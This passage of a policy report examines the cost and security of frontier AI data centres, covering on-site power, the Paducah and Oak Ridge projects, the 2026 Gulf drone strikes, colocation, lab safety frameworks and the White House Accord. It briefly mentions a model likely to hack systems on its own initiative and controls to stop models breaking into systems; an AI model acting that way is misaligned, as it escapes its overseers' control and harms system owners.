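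| Large gas plant | About $2.4 billion (2025) | About 6 years at Paducah | Depends on a pipeline |
| Batteries, four hours | About $1 billion | About 2 years at Paducah | Empty within hours |
| New nuclear | About $16 billion (Vogtle) | About a decade | Few, in an emergency, if the plant is on site |
| New geothermal | Uncertain | Uncertain at this scale | Plant and wells need guarding |

### Does on-site power make a site safer?

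A site with its own power plant can keep running when the grid fails, whether from a storm or an attack hundreds of miles away. If the plant and its cables are inside the fence, outsiders also have fewer chances to tap the power lines for signals.

A data centre that runs on its own gas plant depends on a pipeline instead of the grid. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in February 2024 that hackers working for China had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. The FBI identified about 200 organisations that the hackers had compromised, and American Security Project notes that 13 of them were gas pipeline operators. Nuclear and geothermal plants are less exposed to fuel disruption, because a reactor can run for a year or more on one load of fuel and a geothermal plant needs none.

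On-site power also gives the guards more to protect. The plans for Paducah set aside 600 acres for the data centre, 200 for the gas plant and 300 for the batteries, so power equipment would take up 45% of the land. This equipment needs its own technicians, deliveries and control systems, and each of these gives a spy or saboteur another way in. A secure site would have to keep the plant's control systems completely separate from the network that holds the model.

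For most sites, the best arrangement is probably a grid connection with enough on-site power to continue the most important work if the grid supply is lost. Batteries alone would give staff time to save a model in training and shut down safely.

### RAND's comparison of 22 sites

RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026), published in March, is the broadest comparison of possible American locations. It covers 17 Department of Energy (DOE) sites, two private data centres and three retired power plants, and considers which could support very large AI data centres by 2030. The researchers judged each site on five groups of characteristics:

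- energy supply
- the energy system
- supporting infrastructure
- environmental factors
- governance and the local community

Most sites showed moderate potential. The Stargate campus and the Pantex Plant, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri ranked highest. Stargate's high rank is unsurprising, because its owners had already done much of the work of getting power there.

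Pantex, the main American site for assembling and dismantling nuclear weapons, is more interesting for security because it already has armed guards and staff with clearances. RCR Wireless' *Where are the 16 data center, AI infra federal sites?* lists two possible plots for data centres there, one of about 380 acres and another of 5,700 acres that the government leases from Texas Tech University.

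The ranking is a poor guide to where a secure site should go, because none of RAND's five groups covers exposure to attack. A site could score well even if a public road ran through it or it relied on a single vulnerable power line. The method also favours places with existing infrastructure, which makes sense for a 2030 deadline but could count against a remote site that would be easier to defend.

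The government had already chosen its first locations in July 2025, when DOE picked Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah. None of these is in RAND's top three. In March 2026 DOE announced another project at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment site in Ohio that RAND rates as having medium potential.

### The Paducah project

The Paducah site enriched uranium from the early 1950s until 2013. Enrichment uses a lot of electricity and water, so the site still has high-capacity power lines and a water plant designed for 30 million gallons a day. The U.S. Department of Energy asked for offers in November 2025, and in July 2026 it selected the investment company Brookfield to build and run a data centre and NextEra to supply the power. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*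 (2026) describes a private investment of more than $100 billion.

The developers' fact sheet, Paducah American Energy Hub (2026), gives these plans:

| Part | Capacity | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Up to 1.8 GW | 2028 |
| Batteries | 2.6 GW | 2028 |
| Gas plant | Up to 2 GW | 2032 |

The data centre could therefore run for four years before its gas plant is ready. Until then, it would have to take electricity from the grid and use the batteries when local demand peaks. If the batteries can supply their full 2.6 GW for four hours, they could run the whole campus for nearly six hours.

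NextEra Energy (2026) says the campus will have over 1.2 GW of computing capacity and up to 4.6 GW of "dedicated generation". The second figure includes both the gas plant and the batteries, but only the gas plant generates power. Its capacity is 2 GW, just 11% more than the campus could draw. If the plant had four equal units and one was out for repair, the other three would provide 1.5 GW, so even in 2032 the campus would need the grid or have to switch off some of its computers.

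The $100 billion is more than the usual cost estimates. At Bernstein's October price, an ordinary 1.8 GW data centre costs about $71 billion. At the prices above, the gas plant would add $4.8 billion and four-hour batteries $2.6 billion, for a total of about $78 billion. The rest could cover new power lines, financing, more expensive chips or a security premium of 19%, the middle estimate for SL5, although the announcements do not mention a security premium.

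The project is at an early stage. Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that technical and environmental studies are under way and that the final locations of the power equipment are undecided. The agreement to supply electricity still needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator when DOE announced the project. DOE gives a completion date of 2031, while NextEra gives 2032.

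The developers expect to host America's most advanced AI companies but do not name any customers. A building that opens in 2028 needs a design soon, and the developers need a customer to tell them whether to include security features such as shielded halls or space for isolated networks.

### What federal land adds to security

Neither the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) nor the developers have announced a security standard for the Paducah data centre. DOE's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026) says the investment will strengthen national security and that the campus will use about 785 acres of leased land, but it gives no rules for guards, staff or construction. The lease may contain such rules.

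DOE's terms for Oak Ridge give a better idea of what a federal landlord asks for. U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offers two areas near a national laboratory, with about 245 acres in total. Its main security terms are:

- The tenant must be an American organisation with majority American ownership and control.
- DOE checks every bidder for undue foreign influence and keeps checking during the lease. Tenants must report relevant changes within 15 business days.
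- Construction must meet DOE's security requirements, and the tenant has to put up a fence if DOE considers one necessary.
- The tenant may not do anything that harms the security of the DOE site.
- DOE must approve any sublease in writing.

These rules give some protection against a hostile owner, but they mostly protect the government's own work and do not require the tenant to guard a model against theft. Both areas have "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions". One is outside the laboratory's fence, on both sides of a state highway, and the other is next to a history museum with daily visitors.

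The owner of a data centre on DOE land would therefore have a vetted landlord and perhaps some watchful neighbours, but would still pay for almost everything in the SL5 Standard. Federal land may not save much time either. The four sites come "as is", and Perkins Coie warns that tenants must negotiate complex leases, pass environmental reviews and arrange their own grid connections. DOE expected bidders to allow 6 to 18 months for development and one to two years for construction, or up to three and a half years in total.

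### A cheap attack on an expensive site

During Harris and Harris's tour of a working AI data centre in November 2024, a former special forces operator described an attack to them. By their summary, it would cost $20,000 to $30,000 and could put a $2 billion facility out of action for over six months. The site's head of security thought repairs might take a year.

At Epoch AI's rates, six months of capital charges on a $2 billion facility come to about $200 million. The damage would be more than 6,000 times the cost of the attack, not counting lost customers or research.

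This was an expert judgement. Nobody carried out the attack, and outsiders cannot check whether it would work because Harris and Harris redacted the details at their sources' request. The repair time is easier to believe, because it came from the person responsible for the site and many critical parts have waiting lists of several years. The team also found a second serious weakness during the same visit.

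The cheapest versions of the attack are easy to block, but Harris and Harris do not think anyone can build an impenetrable data centre. They suggest instead making an attack difficult enough that the United States could tell who was responsible and threaten to retaliate. They want people with experience of such operations to test new sites at the design stage.

Spare parts would help whatever the method of attack. On Bernstein's 2025 figures, the transformers for a 1 GW site cost about $1.8 billion, so one spare for every ten would cost about $0.2 billion. If the spares prevented a six-month shutdown costing $3.5 billion, they would pay for themselves if the chance of such a shutdown over the site's life were at least about 5%. Waiting lists are long, which is a reason to order spares with the original equipment.

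In the United States, ordinary criminals and activists may be more likely to attack data centres than foreign commandos. The American Security Project expects most physical attacks on American data centres to come from people inside the country, and reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment. In industry surveys, 61% of professionals now name physical security as a leading threat to data centres, up from 40% in 2024.

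### The Gulf attacks of March 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and that a strike near the third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure. The American Security Project describes this as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site supported American military and intelligence operations.

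AWS reported damage to buildings and power supplies, and said that firefighting had in some cases caused "additional water damage" (Fortune, 2026). An operator can therefore lose computers even if a drone hits another part of the building.

The damage proved much worse than it first seemed. In early March AWS said recovery in the Emirates was progressing. By 30 April it expected repairs to take several months and had suspended billing in the region, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In September it gave up on restoring the Bahrain facility and part of its Emirati operation, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

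Cloud companies normally guard against failures by dividing a region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and cooling. These protect well against a fire or a power cut, but they are close enough together for one military campaign to reach them all. AWS had three zones in the Emirates. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS could not recover data stored only in one of them, and that damage to several zones had taken the whole Bahrain region offline. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

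### What protection costs

Walls and guards do little to stop drones. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming and air defence as possible measures, but warns that they are costly and may not reliably stop a long series of attacks by cheap drones. An attacker can also attack the power supply outside the site.

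American Security Project calls for at least $2 billion of extra spending on cyber and physical defences for American AI data centres by 2030. That is a small sum for a whole country, since in the middle case SL5 would add $3.8 billion to the cost of buildings, power and cooling at a single 1 GW site. The $2 billion might pay for better barriers, sensors and monitoring at many sites, but not for rebuilding them to survive a military attack.

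After the strikes, the Emirates considered putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Land and buildings cost about $4.5 billion for an ordinary 1 GW site, so if building underground doubled that, the site's total cost would rise by 11%. Building underground would protect the computers, which make up two thirds of the site's value, and the data on them. But a gigawatt of computing produces a gigawatt of heat, and the equipment that releases it has to stay on the surface, as do the power lines. An attack could still shut down a buried site for months, though the owner would be much less likely to lose everything.

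Distance from likely enemies protects the whole site, including the parts that cannot go underground. For a country like the United States, building at home is probably the cheapest defence against attacks like those in the Gulf.

### Sites abroad

Some countries offer plentiful energy, fast permits and large subsidies, and Gulf states also invest directly in AI companies' infrastructure. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Local opposition in the United States, where several states are considering bans on new data centres, makes such offers more attractive.

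Brookings identifies three risks besides physical attack. A foreign government may have the legal power to demand data or change how a site operates. It may also gain leverage over the United States if American companies come to depend on sites they cannot easily move. And spies may find it easier to steal model weights or tamper with equipment where American authorities have less control.

The United States is already one of the fastest places in the world to get power for a data centre, which weakens the case for going abroad to get it. A foreign site may still be worthwhile for serving nearby customers, who get faster responses from it. Training does not have to be near users, so a company can keep it in the United States.

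That division of work reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a company has to put a copy of the model abroad to serve customers there, and a thief needs only one copy. A sensible rule would be to send abroad only models whose theft the company could tolerate, and to keep its newest models and the research on them in the United States.

### Rented space in shared buildings

A company can also rent space in somebody else's data centre instead of building its own, an arrangement called colocation. Shah and Feldman (2026) write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that colocation accounts for over 90% of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity. Tenants share power, cooling and network connections, and landlords seldom tell them who the other tenants are.

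Shah and Feldman worry that an American company could train a model inches from a Chinese tenant's servers. Technicians, often on short contracts, replace equipment constantly, so one could plant a listening device or swap in an altered part. Flaws in shared software and management systems can also let one tenant see or disrupt another's work.

That example fits small deployments better than frontier training. A company that needs tens of thousands of chips usually takes a whole hall or building, where it can control who enters. It still has to trust the landlord with power and cooling, and it cannot be sure who built the building. Confidential computing helps with the software risks, but Nvidia does not claim that its version stops sophisticated physical attacks.

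American rules do little to make data centres more secure. A January 2025 regulation would have required companies to keep model weights on servers separate from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. In early 2026, the government also shelved a plan to restrict Chinese equipment in American data centres.

A company that wants to rent hundreds of megawatts of capacity would probably have to wait for a new building, because vacancies have been near zero for three years. It could ask for security features in the design of that building, and would then have much less reason to accept a weakly protected hall.

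### One large site or several smaller ones?

Spreading computing over several sites makes it harder to destroy but easier to steal from. Suppose that each site has a 5% chance a year of an attack that shuts it down and a 2% chance of a theft of the weights, and that what happens at one site does not affect the others. If every site holds a copy of the model, the yearly risks are:

| Risk | One site | Five sites, each a fifth of the size |
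|---|---|---|
| Losing all computing | 5% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Losing at least some computing | 5% | 23% |
| Average share of computing lost | 5% | 5% |
| Theft of the weights | 2% | 10% |

The chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, where *q* is the chance at each site and *n* is the number of sites. Five sites would also need five sets of guards and secure entrances. If the company divided a fixed security budget among them, each site would be less secure and the risk of theft would rise above 10%.

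Using several sites protects less against destruction than the table suggests if an enemy can attack them together, as Iran did. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* makes a similar point about spreading data within one region. Sites have to be hundreds of miles apart and on different power grids. Preferably, they should also have different suppliers, because a hidden flaw in one type of equipment could disable all of them at once.

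Training limits how far a company can divide its computing among sites. The earlier RAND study projected that a single training run could need 1 GW in one place by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, unless developers learned to spread the work across sites. Eight gigawatts is more than four times the planned size of the Paducah campus. The SL5 Standard makes spreading the work harder, since it prohibits a network connection between the isolated enclaves that hold the weights.

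A complete second site would protect against the destruction of the first, but it would cost another $40 billion per GW and create another target for thieves. A cheaper plan is to train at one well-protected site and regularly carry encrypted copies of the model to a distant vault, with the decryption keys stored somewhere else. The company could then lose months of computing in an attack, but it would still have the model. AWS customers permanently lost data when the only copy was in the damaged zone.

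## Who would pay

AI companies pay for their own security and decide how much to buy. No American law or order appears to require a private company to protect a data centre against a leading intelligence agency.

In the middle case, a 1 GW site built to SL5 costs $7.5 billion more than an ordinary site with the same output. At Epoch AI's rates for spreading capital costs, this would add about $1.3 billion a year, or about 15%, to the cost of the site's computing. A company could pass some of this on to customers, but an air-gapped site does not serve the public, so most of the cost would fall on shareholders unless a government helped pay.

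### Why a company may spend too little

The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published Nevo's proposal for reaching SL5, calls this a market failure. An AI company pays for all of its security but suffers only part of the damage from a theft, because a thief can also use the model against the public. The company may also fall behind its rivals if it spends enough to keep out China's best hackers and they do not.

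An invented example shows how the race affects the decision. Two rival laboratories can each spend $7.5 billion on security, which would save each of them $10 billion in expected losses from theft. A laboratory that does this alone also loses $10 billion of business to its faster rival. The table shows the first laboratory's gain or loss in billions of dollars:

| | Rival buys security | Rival does not |
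|---|---|---|
| Laboratory buys security | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| Laboratory does not | +10 | 0 |

Each laboratory earns more by skipping security, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it, although each would be $2.5 billion better off if both bought it. A rule requiring both to buy it would solve this without public money, and the laboratories might welcome it.

If security saved each laboratory only $5 billion, the rule would cost each a net $2.5 billion and they would probably oppose it. The rule would still be worthwhile if it spared the public more than $5 billion of harm in total, but somebody would have to force or pay the laboratories to comply. Nobody appears to have published a good estimate of what a theft would cost a laboratory, so it is hard to tell which case is more realistic.

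A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a more cynical account. He guessed that the company's leaders expected at most a minor penalty for bad security, whereas if they fell behind they would lose "all their power and chance at glory". He had no direct knowledge of their thinking, and not all the other insiders agreed.

Customers can supply some of the missing incentive to pay for security. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, expect businesses and governments to be cautious buyers who care about security. Consumers find security harder to judge. A laboratory that uses a model only for its own research has no customers to demand it, and the SL5 Standard is mainly meant for that situation.

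Acting alone also achieves less than it seems to. If a laboratory with a three-month lead secures its weights but its closest rival does not, a thief can steal the rival's model, which is only three months behind.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a published framework that ties safeguards to what their models can do. All three have left themselves room to do less if their competitors do less.

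| Company and version | Security it describes | Position on acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | At least its present protections; about SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry at higher capabilities | Cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its own "High" standard of security controls, not tied to RAND's scale | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards |
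| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability | Adoption may depend on whether others do the same |

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It also narrowed the company's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

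In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it presented as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI, a research institute in Oxford, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some of the old commitments became recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, says that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4 was still current in early December 2026, according to Anthropic's online list of versions.

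The policy recommends security of roughly SL4 for models that could replace the few experts who know how to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic takes automating AI research to mean either replacing all its research staff at no more than five times their cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress.

For the second kind, Anthropic's own plan is to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, keep logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for signs of spying or sabotage. It also sets public goals in a separate roadmap and grades itself on them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. None of this obliges Anthropic to have an SL4 building when it has a model that needs one.

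The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the recommendations describe what it would take to keep everyone safe, so by Anthropic's own account anything less is not enough. Anthropic's answer is that no single developer can keep everyone safe. That answer is fair for a danger such as misuse, since a criminal refused by one company can turn to another. It is weaker for theft, because better security makes a company's own weights safer whatever its rivals do, even if the public gains less than it would from a rule for everyone.

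Before OpenAI can use its escape clause to lower its requirements, it must confirm that a rival has released such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. These conditions would prevent OpenAI from lowering its requirements quietly, but OpenAI itself decides whether most of them are met.

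Google DeepMind's framework is the most specific about RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. The company described these as levels for the whole field, because one company's protection does little for society if others provide none.

This fits the market failure argument well, but a company that just didn't want to pay for security would have reason to write much the same thing.

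### A delay that Anthropic chose

Better evidence comes from what companies do when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its latest model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company was holding back the public release and limiting use by its own staff because, without better safeguards, the model was more likely to help criminals or to hack systems on its own initiative. Amodei said he might extend the delay in January.

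Reports differ on what Anthropic paused. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in general release, whereas the Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a delay in training. The cost depends on which was paused. A late release loses sales, but a laboratory whose research fell six weeks behind would need about 13% more computing to catch up, if algorithms keep doubling in efficiency every eight months.

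Anthropic accepted this delay although no law required it to, which disproves the simplest version of the market failure argument, that competition rules out any voluntary sacrifice. But the company used the time to improve its monitoring and its filters against misuse, neither of which needs a new building. Six weeks is also far less than the year or more that SL5 could take.

Amodei does not want to rely on such gestures. He asked for a law that would let a federal centre decide when a training pause is warranted, and suggested that Anthropic would not let its competitors overtake it. He preferred pauses to a cap on computing for AI research, because a company can end a pause sooner by making its technology safer.

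### Faster permits in exchange for security

In early 2025, the Institute for Progress proposed that the government reward companies for security with faster construction instead of cash. The government would set up Special Compute Zones, where companies could quickly build groups of AI data centres that draw at least 5 GW. In return, the companies would have to protect their technology against the most sophisticated attackers. Datta (2025), one of the proposal's main proponents, explains in the talk *Compute in America* that companies want energy quickly and the government can speed up access to it, so the government can ask for security.

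The government's side of the bargain has several parts:

- **Land.** Agencies would list federal land and old power plants that are suitable for data centres.
- **Permits.** Projects with little environmental impact would skip the full review under NEPA, the law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions.
- **Equipment.** The president would use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed for national defence, to move data centres to the front of the queue for turbines and transformers.
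- **Finance.** The government would lend money for new kinds of power plant that private lenders consider too risky.

Datta thinks permits are slow mainly because the threat of lawsuits leads agencies to spend years making each decision hard to challenge. His example is Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a power line that entered the regulatory process in 2014. It had its first approvals by 2020, but lawsuits delayed its completion until 2024.

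The bargain works only if the time saved is worth more than the cost of security. In the Carnegie model, opening a 1 GW site a year sooner is worth $5.4 billion, and 18 months sooner is worth $8.8 billion. A company would therefore break even on the $7.5 billion premium if the government saved it about 16 months. Saving that much time is plausible where the wait for a grid connection is four years or more, but much less so for a site with its own generators, which takes only about 18 months to start operating anyway.

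The security measures that the Institute for Progress listed would probably cost much less than $7.5 billion. Companies would have to meet existing federal standards, such as the top level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors and the strictest rules for cloud services that hold unclassified government data. These standards mostly protect sensitive but unclassified information, and the Institute admits that they would not be enough to stop the best attackers.

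Government agencies would help design sites, screen staff and track shipments of equipment, and would send their own hackers to test the defences. Taxpayers would therefore bear part of the cost, through the agencies' staff time and expertise rather than through grants. This arrangement makes sense even if companies should pay for everything else, because no company can buy classified intelligence about foreign spies.

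The federal government has attached conditions to its help before. Companies that took money for chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022 had to show how they would protect secret manufacturing processes, and the Commerce Department can demand the money back if they break the terms.

A company can avoid the bargain by building on private land with private money, since NEPA applies only when a federal agency is involved. The Institute's best answer to this is its offer of priority for equipment, because turbines are scarce wherever a company builds. But giving one buyer priority makes the others wait longer, so electric utilities and their customers would bear some of the cost of making AI secure.

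### What became of the bargain

President Biden's executive order of January 2025 was a first attempt. It opened federal land to AI data centres and set some security requirements for the companies. The Institute for Progress argued that the order did too little to speed up permits and relieve equipment shortages, required clean energy when gas was the quickest option, and set security requirements that were too weak.

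President Trump dealt with the first two complaints but not the third. His order of 23 July 2025 revoked Biden's and told agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and their power supplies. Its opening, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, describes data centres as essential to national security, but the order did not require companies to meet any level of protection against spies to get faster permits. Companies could now get much of what the Institute wanted to trade, and give nothing in return.

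The AI Action Plan, released the same day, did call for secure data centres, but for the government's own use. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes the passage on military and intelligence data centres, which are to be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That standard is close to RAND's description of SL5. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government.

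Secure data centres then received less attention. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, summed up the plan to Congress in January 2026 as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

In 2026 the administration got companies to pledge that they would pay for all the power delivery upgrades their data centres need, so that households would not pay for them through their electricity bills. E&E News' *What to know about Trump’s AI deal* notes that the White House did not specify how much of the grid this covers. Even so, the pledge shows that the government can persuade companies to take on a cost that would otherwise fall on the public. Nobody has negotiated a similar pledge on security, perhaps because voters notice rising electricity bills much more easily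 than the risk of stolen weights.

The executive order of June 2026 concerns AI models rather than data centres. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

In May 2026, Gertz and Kilcrease were still recommending that the government put basic security conditions into its approvals for AI infrastructure, which suggests that it had not yet done so.

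### The September 2026 Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls watch what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
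2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them too.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties, though its text allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms in much the same way.

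A government task force took charge of the Accord and adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December it agreed these dates with the companies, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
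| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

There is no set date for the auditors to finish. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls contain models through software and monitoring. The published terms do not mention walls, guards, shielding, power supplies or the theft of model weights.

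The Accord would also be an awkward tool for securing buildings because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own many of the data centres where other companies' models run, did not sign it. A promise by OpenAI to secure a partner's data hall would achieve little unless the partner also agreed to it.

Each company hires its own auditor, who might be lenient to keep the contract. Reporting to independent board members reduces that risk. Public companies have also long hired the accountants who check their books, but those accountants work to detailed standards and answer to a regulator. AI auditors have neither yet, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. If those standards eventually covered the security of weights, the auditors could inspect data centres too.

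The next table compares what the main American instruments ask of buildings:

| Instrument | Does it require secure buildings? |
|---|---|
| Biden's order, January 2025 | It had initial security requirements for companies, but Trump revoked it within six months or so |
| Trump's permitting order, July 2025 | No |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | It calls for them, for military and intelligence use |
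| Energy Department leases | They contain ownership checks and local site rules, but the Oak Ridge terms do not ask tenants to protect a model |
| June 2026 order | No |
| September 2026 Accord | No |

### Making companies pay for the damage

A government could change how much a theft costs the company without intervening in the data centres themselves. Gertz and Kilcrease want Congress to settle in advance who is legally liable when AI causes harm, and to support a market for insurance against such harm. They also want companies to disclose more about their security, so that investors and customers can reward those with good security.

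Suppose that in the example with two laboratories, security saves each company only $5 billion of its own losses. If liability added another $5 billion to that saving, security would pay for itself as long as both companies bought it. The government would not have to spend anything or choose a building standard, and each company could look for the cheapest way to reduce its risk.

Liability works badly for the largest harms, though. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and a court may never learn that a foreign state used stolen weights. Insurance helps somewhat, since an insurer has reason to inspect a site before anything goes wrong and to charge less if its security is good. But insurers usually exclude acts of war, and an operation by a hostile state might well count as one.

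The government can also pay as a customer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions agreements with eight leading AI companies in May 2026 to use their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. Such buyers can insist on accredited buildings and pay enough to cover their cost. But the money would protect only the copies the government uses and leave the companies' training sites unchanged.

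### A national project

Harris and Harris considered several ways to organise a government-backed project, from nationalising the laboratories to hiring them as contractors. They expect it would have to be a partnership between the government and the companies. Most of the specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving research from day to day. If one department supervised the project, it would probably be Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security.

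Private investors and the government would split the cost according to what investors are willing to fund. Investors would keep paying for better AI and would receive a share of the profits from any model the project could safely sell. The government might also give them tax breaks. It would pay for security, research on controlling AI, and oversight, because "private sector incentives don't get you good enough security".

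On the middle estimate, the government's share for security would be about $7.5 billion for a 1 GW site. Harris and Harris expected large cloud companies to invest $300 billion in 2025, which they note was almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary spending. On that basis, $7.5 billion is just under half a percent of discretionary spending. Paying for the companies' entire investment would take a much larger share, since the largest companies expect to invest more than twice that $300 billion in 2026.

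Nationalisation would be expensive too. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, so taxpayers would have to buy a site worth perhaps $40 billion and then pay to secure it. Adding security to an existing site usually costs more than building it in from the start, so a government with time to wait would do better to pay the extra cost of securing a site that a company already plans to build.

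If the government pays for security and the company pays for the rest, the company has a reason to label ordinary costs as security costs and to put off improvements that it would otherwise have made itself. Shielding and guards are easy to identify as security costs, but a better cooling system or a second power line serves both security and ordinary operations. The government could limit the problem by paying a fixed amount for each security feature that passes an inspection, but someone would first have to work out what each feature should cost.

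Congress would have to approve the money. Harris and Harris suspect it would approve a very large sum only after AI had shown frightening abilities, when it would be too late to set up a secure project. This is a good reason to start with small public prototypes. Harris and Harris also want funds that do not expire at the end of the year, so that a budget dispute would not stop construction.

### Sharing the cost between countries

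Some researchers and politicians, mostly in Europe, want countries to pool money in a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Member states pay for CERN roughly in proportion to their national incomes. CERN's budget is under $2 billion a year, less than a quarter of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates an ordinary gigawatt site costs each year.

The proposed budgets are therefore much larger than CERN's. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that a European institution would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That would buy roughly one ordinary gigawatt site and leave little for staff or extra security.

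In February 2025 the European Commission announced a smaller plan, a €20 billion fund for several AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the plan to CERN. At Bernstein's prices, a site with that many chips costs $9 billion to $15 billion, so the fund could pay in full for only one or two. Companies and national governments would have to provide the rest. The Commission presented the plan as a way to give European researchers and companies more computing power, and did not set a security level comparable to SL4 or SL5.

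CERN is a poor model for a secure laboratory. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, and it depends on thousands of visiting scientists from around the world. A secure AI site would have to do close to the opposite. Each member country would want its own researchers inside, and the least careful country's vetting would determine how easily a spy could get in. The SL5 Task Force has not worked out how to screen foreign staff even for American companies.

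Supporters of a shared project can reply that its members have less reason to spy on it, since they already have a right to the results. The site would still need protection from everyone else. Members could also keep the weights at one heavily guarded site and share computing for less sensitive work, which would bring the cost closer to what Europe has offered so far.

### Chips in supervised sites

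Other proposals would use international sites to limit AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a highly secure multinational laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would gather AI chips without continuing the race to build more advanced AI. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared site open to monitoring by inspectors. By comparison, OpenAI's Abilene campus has the computing power of about a million H100s.

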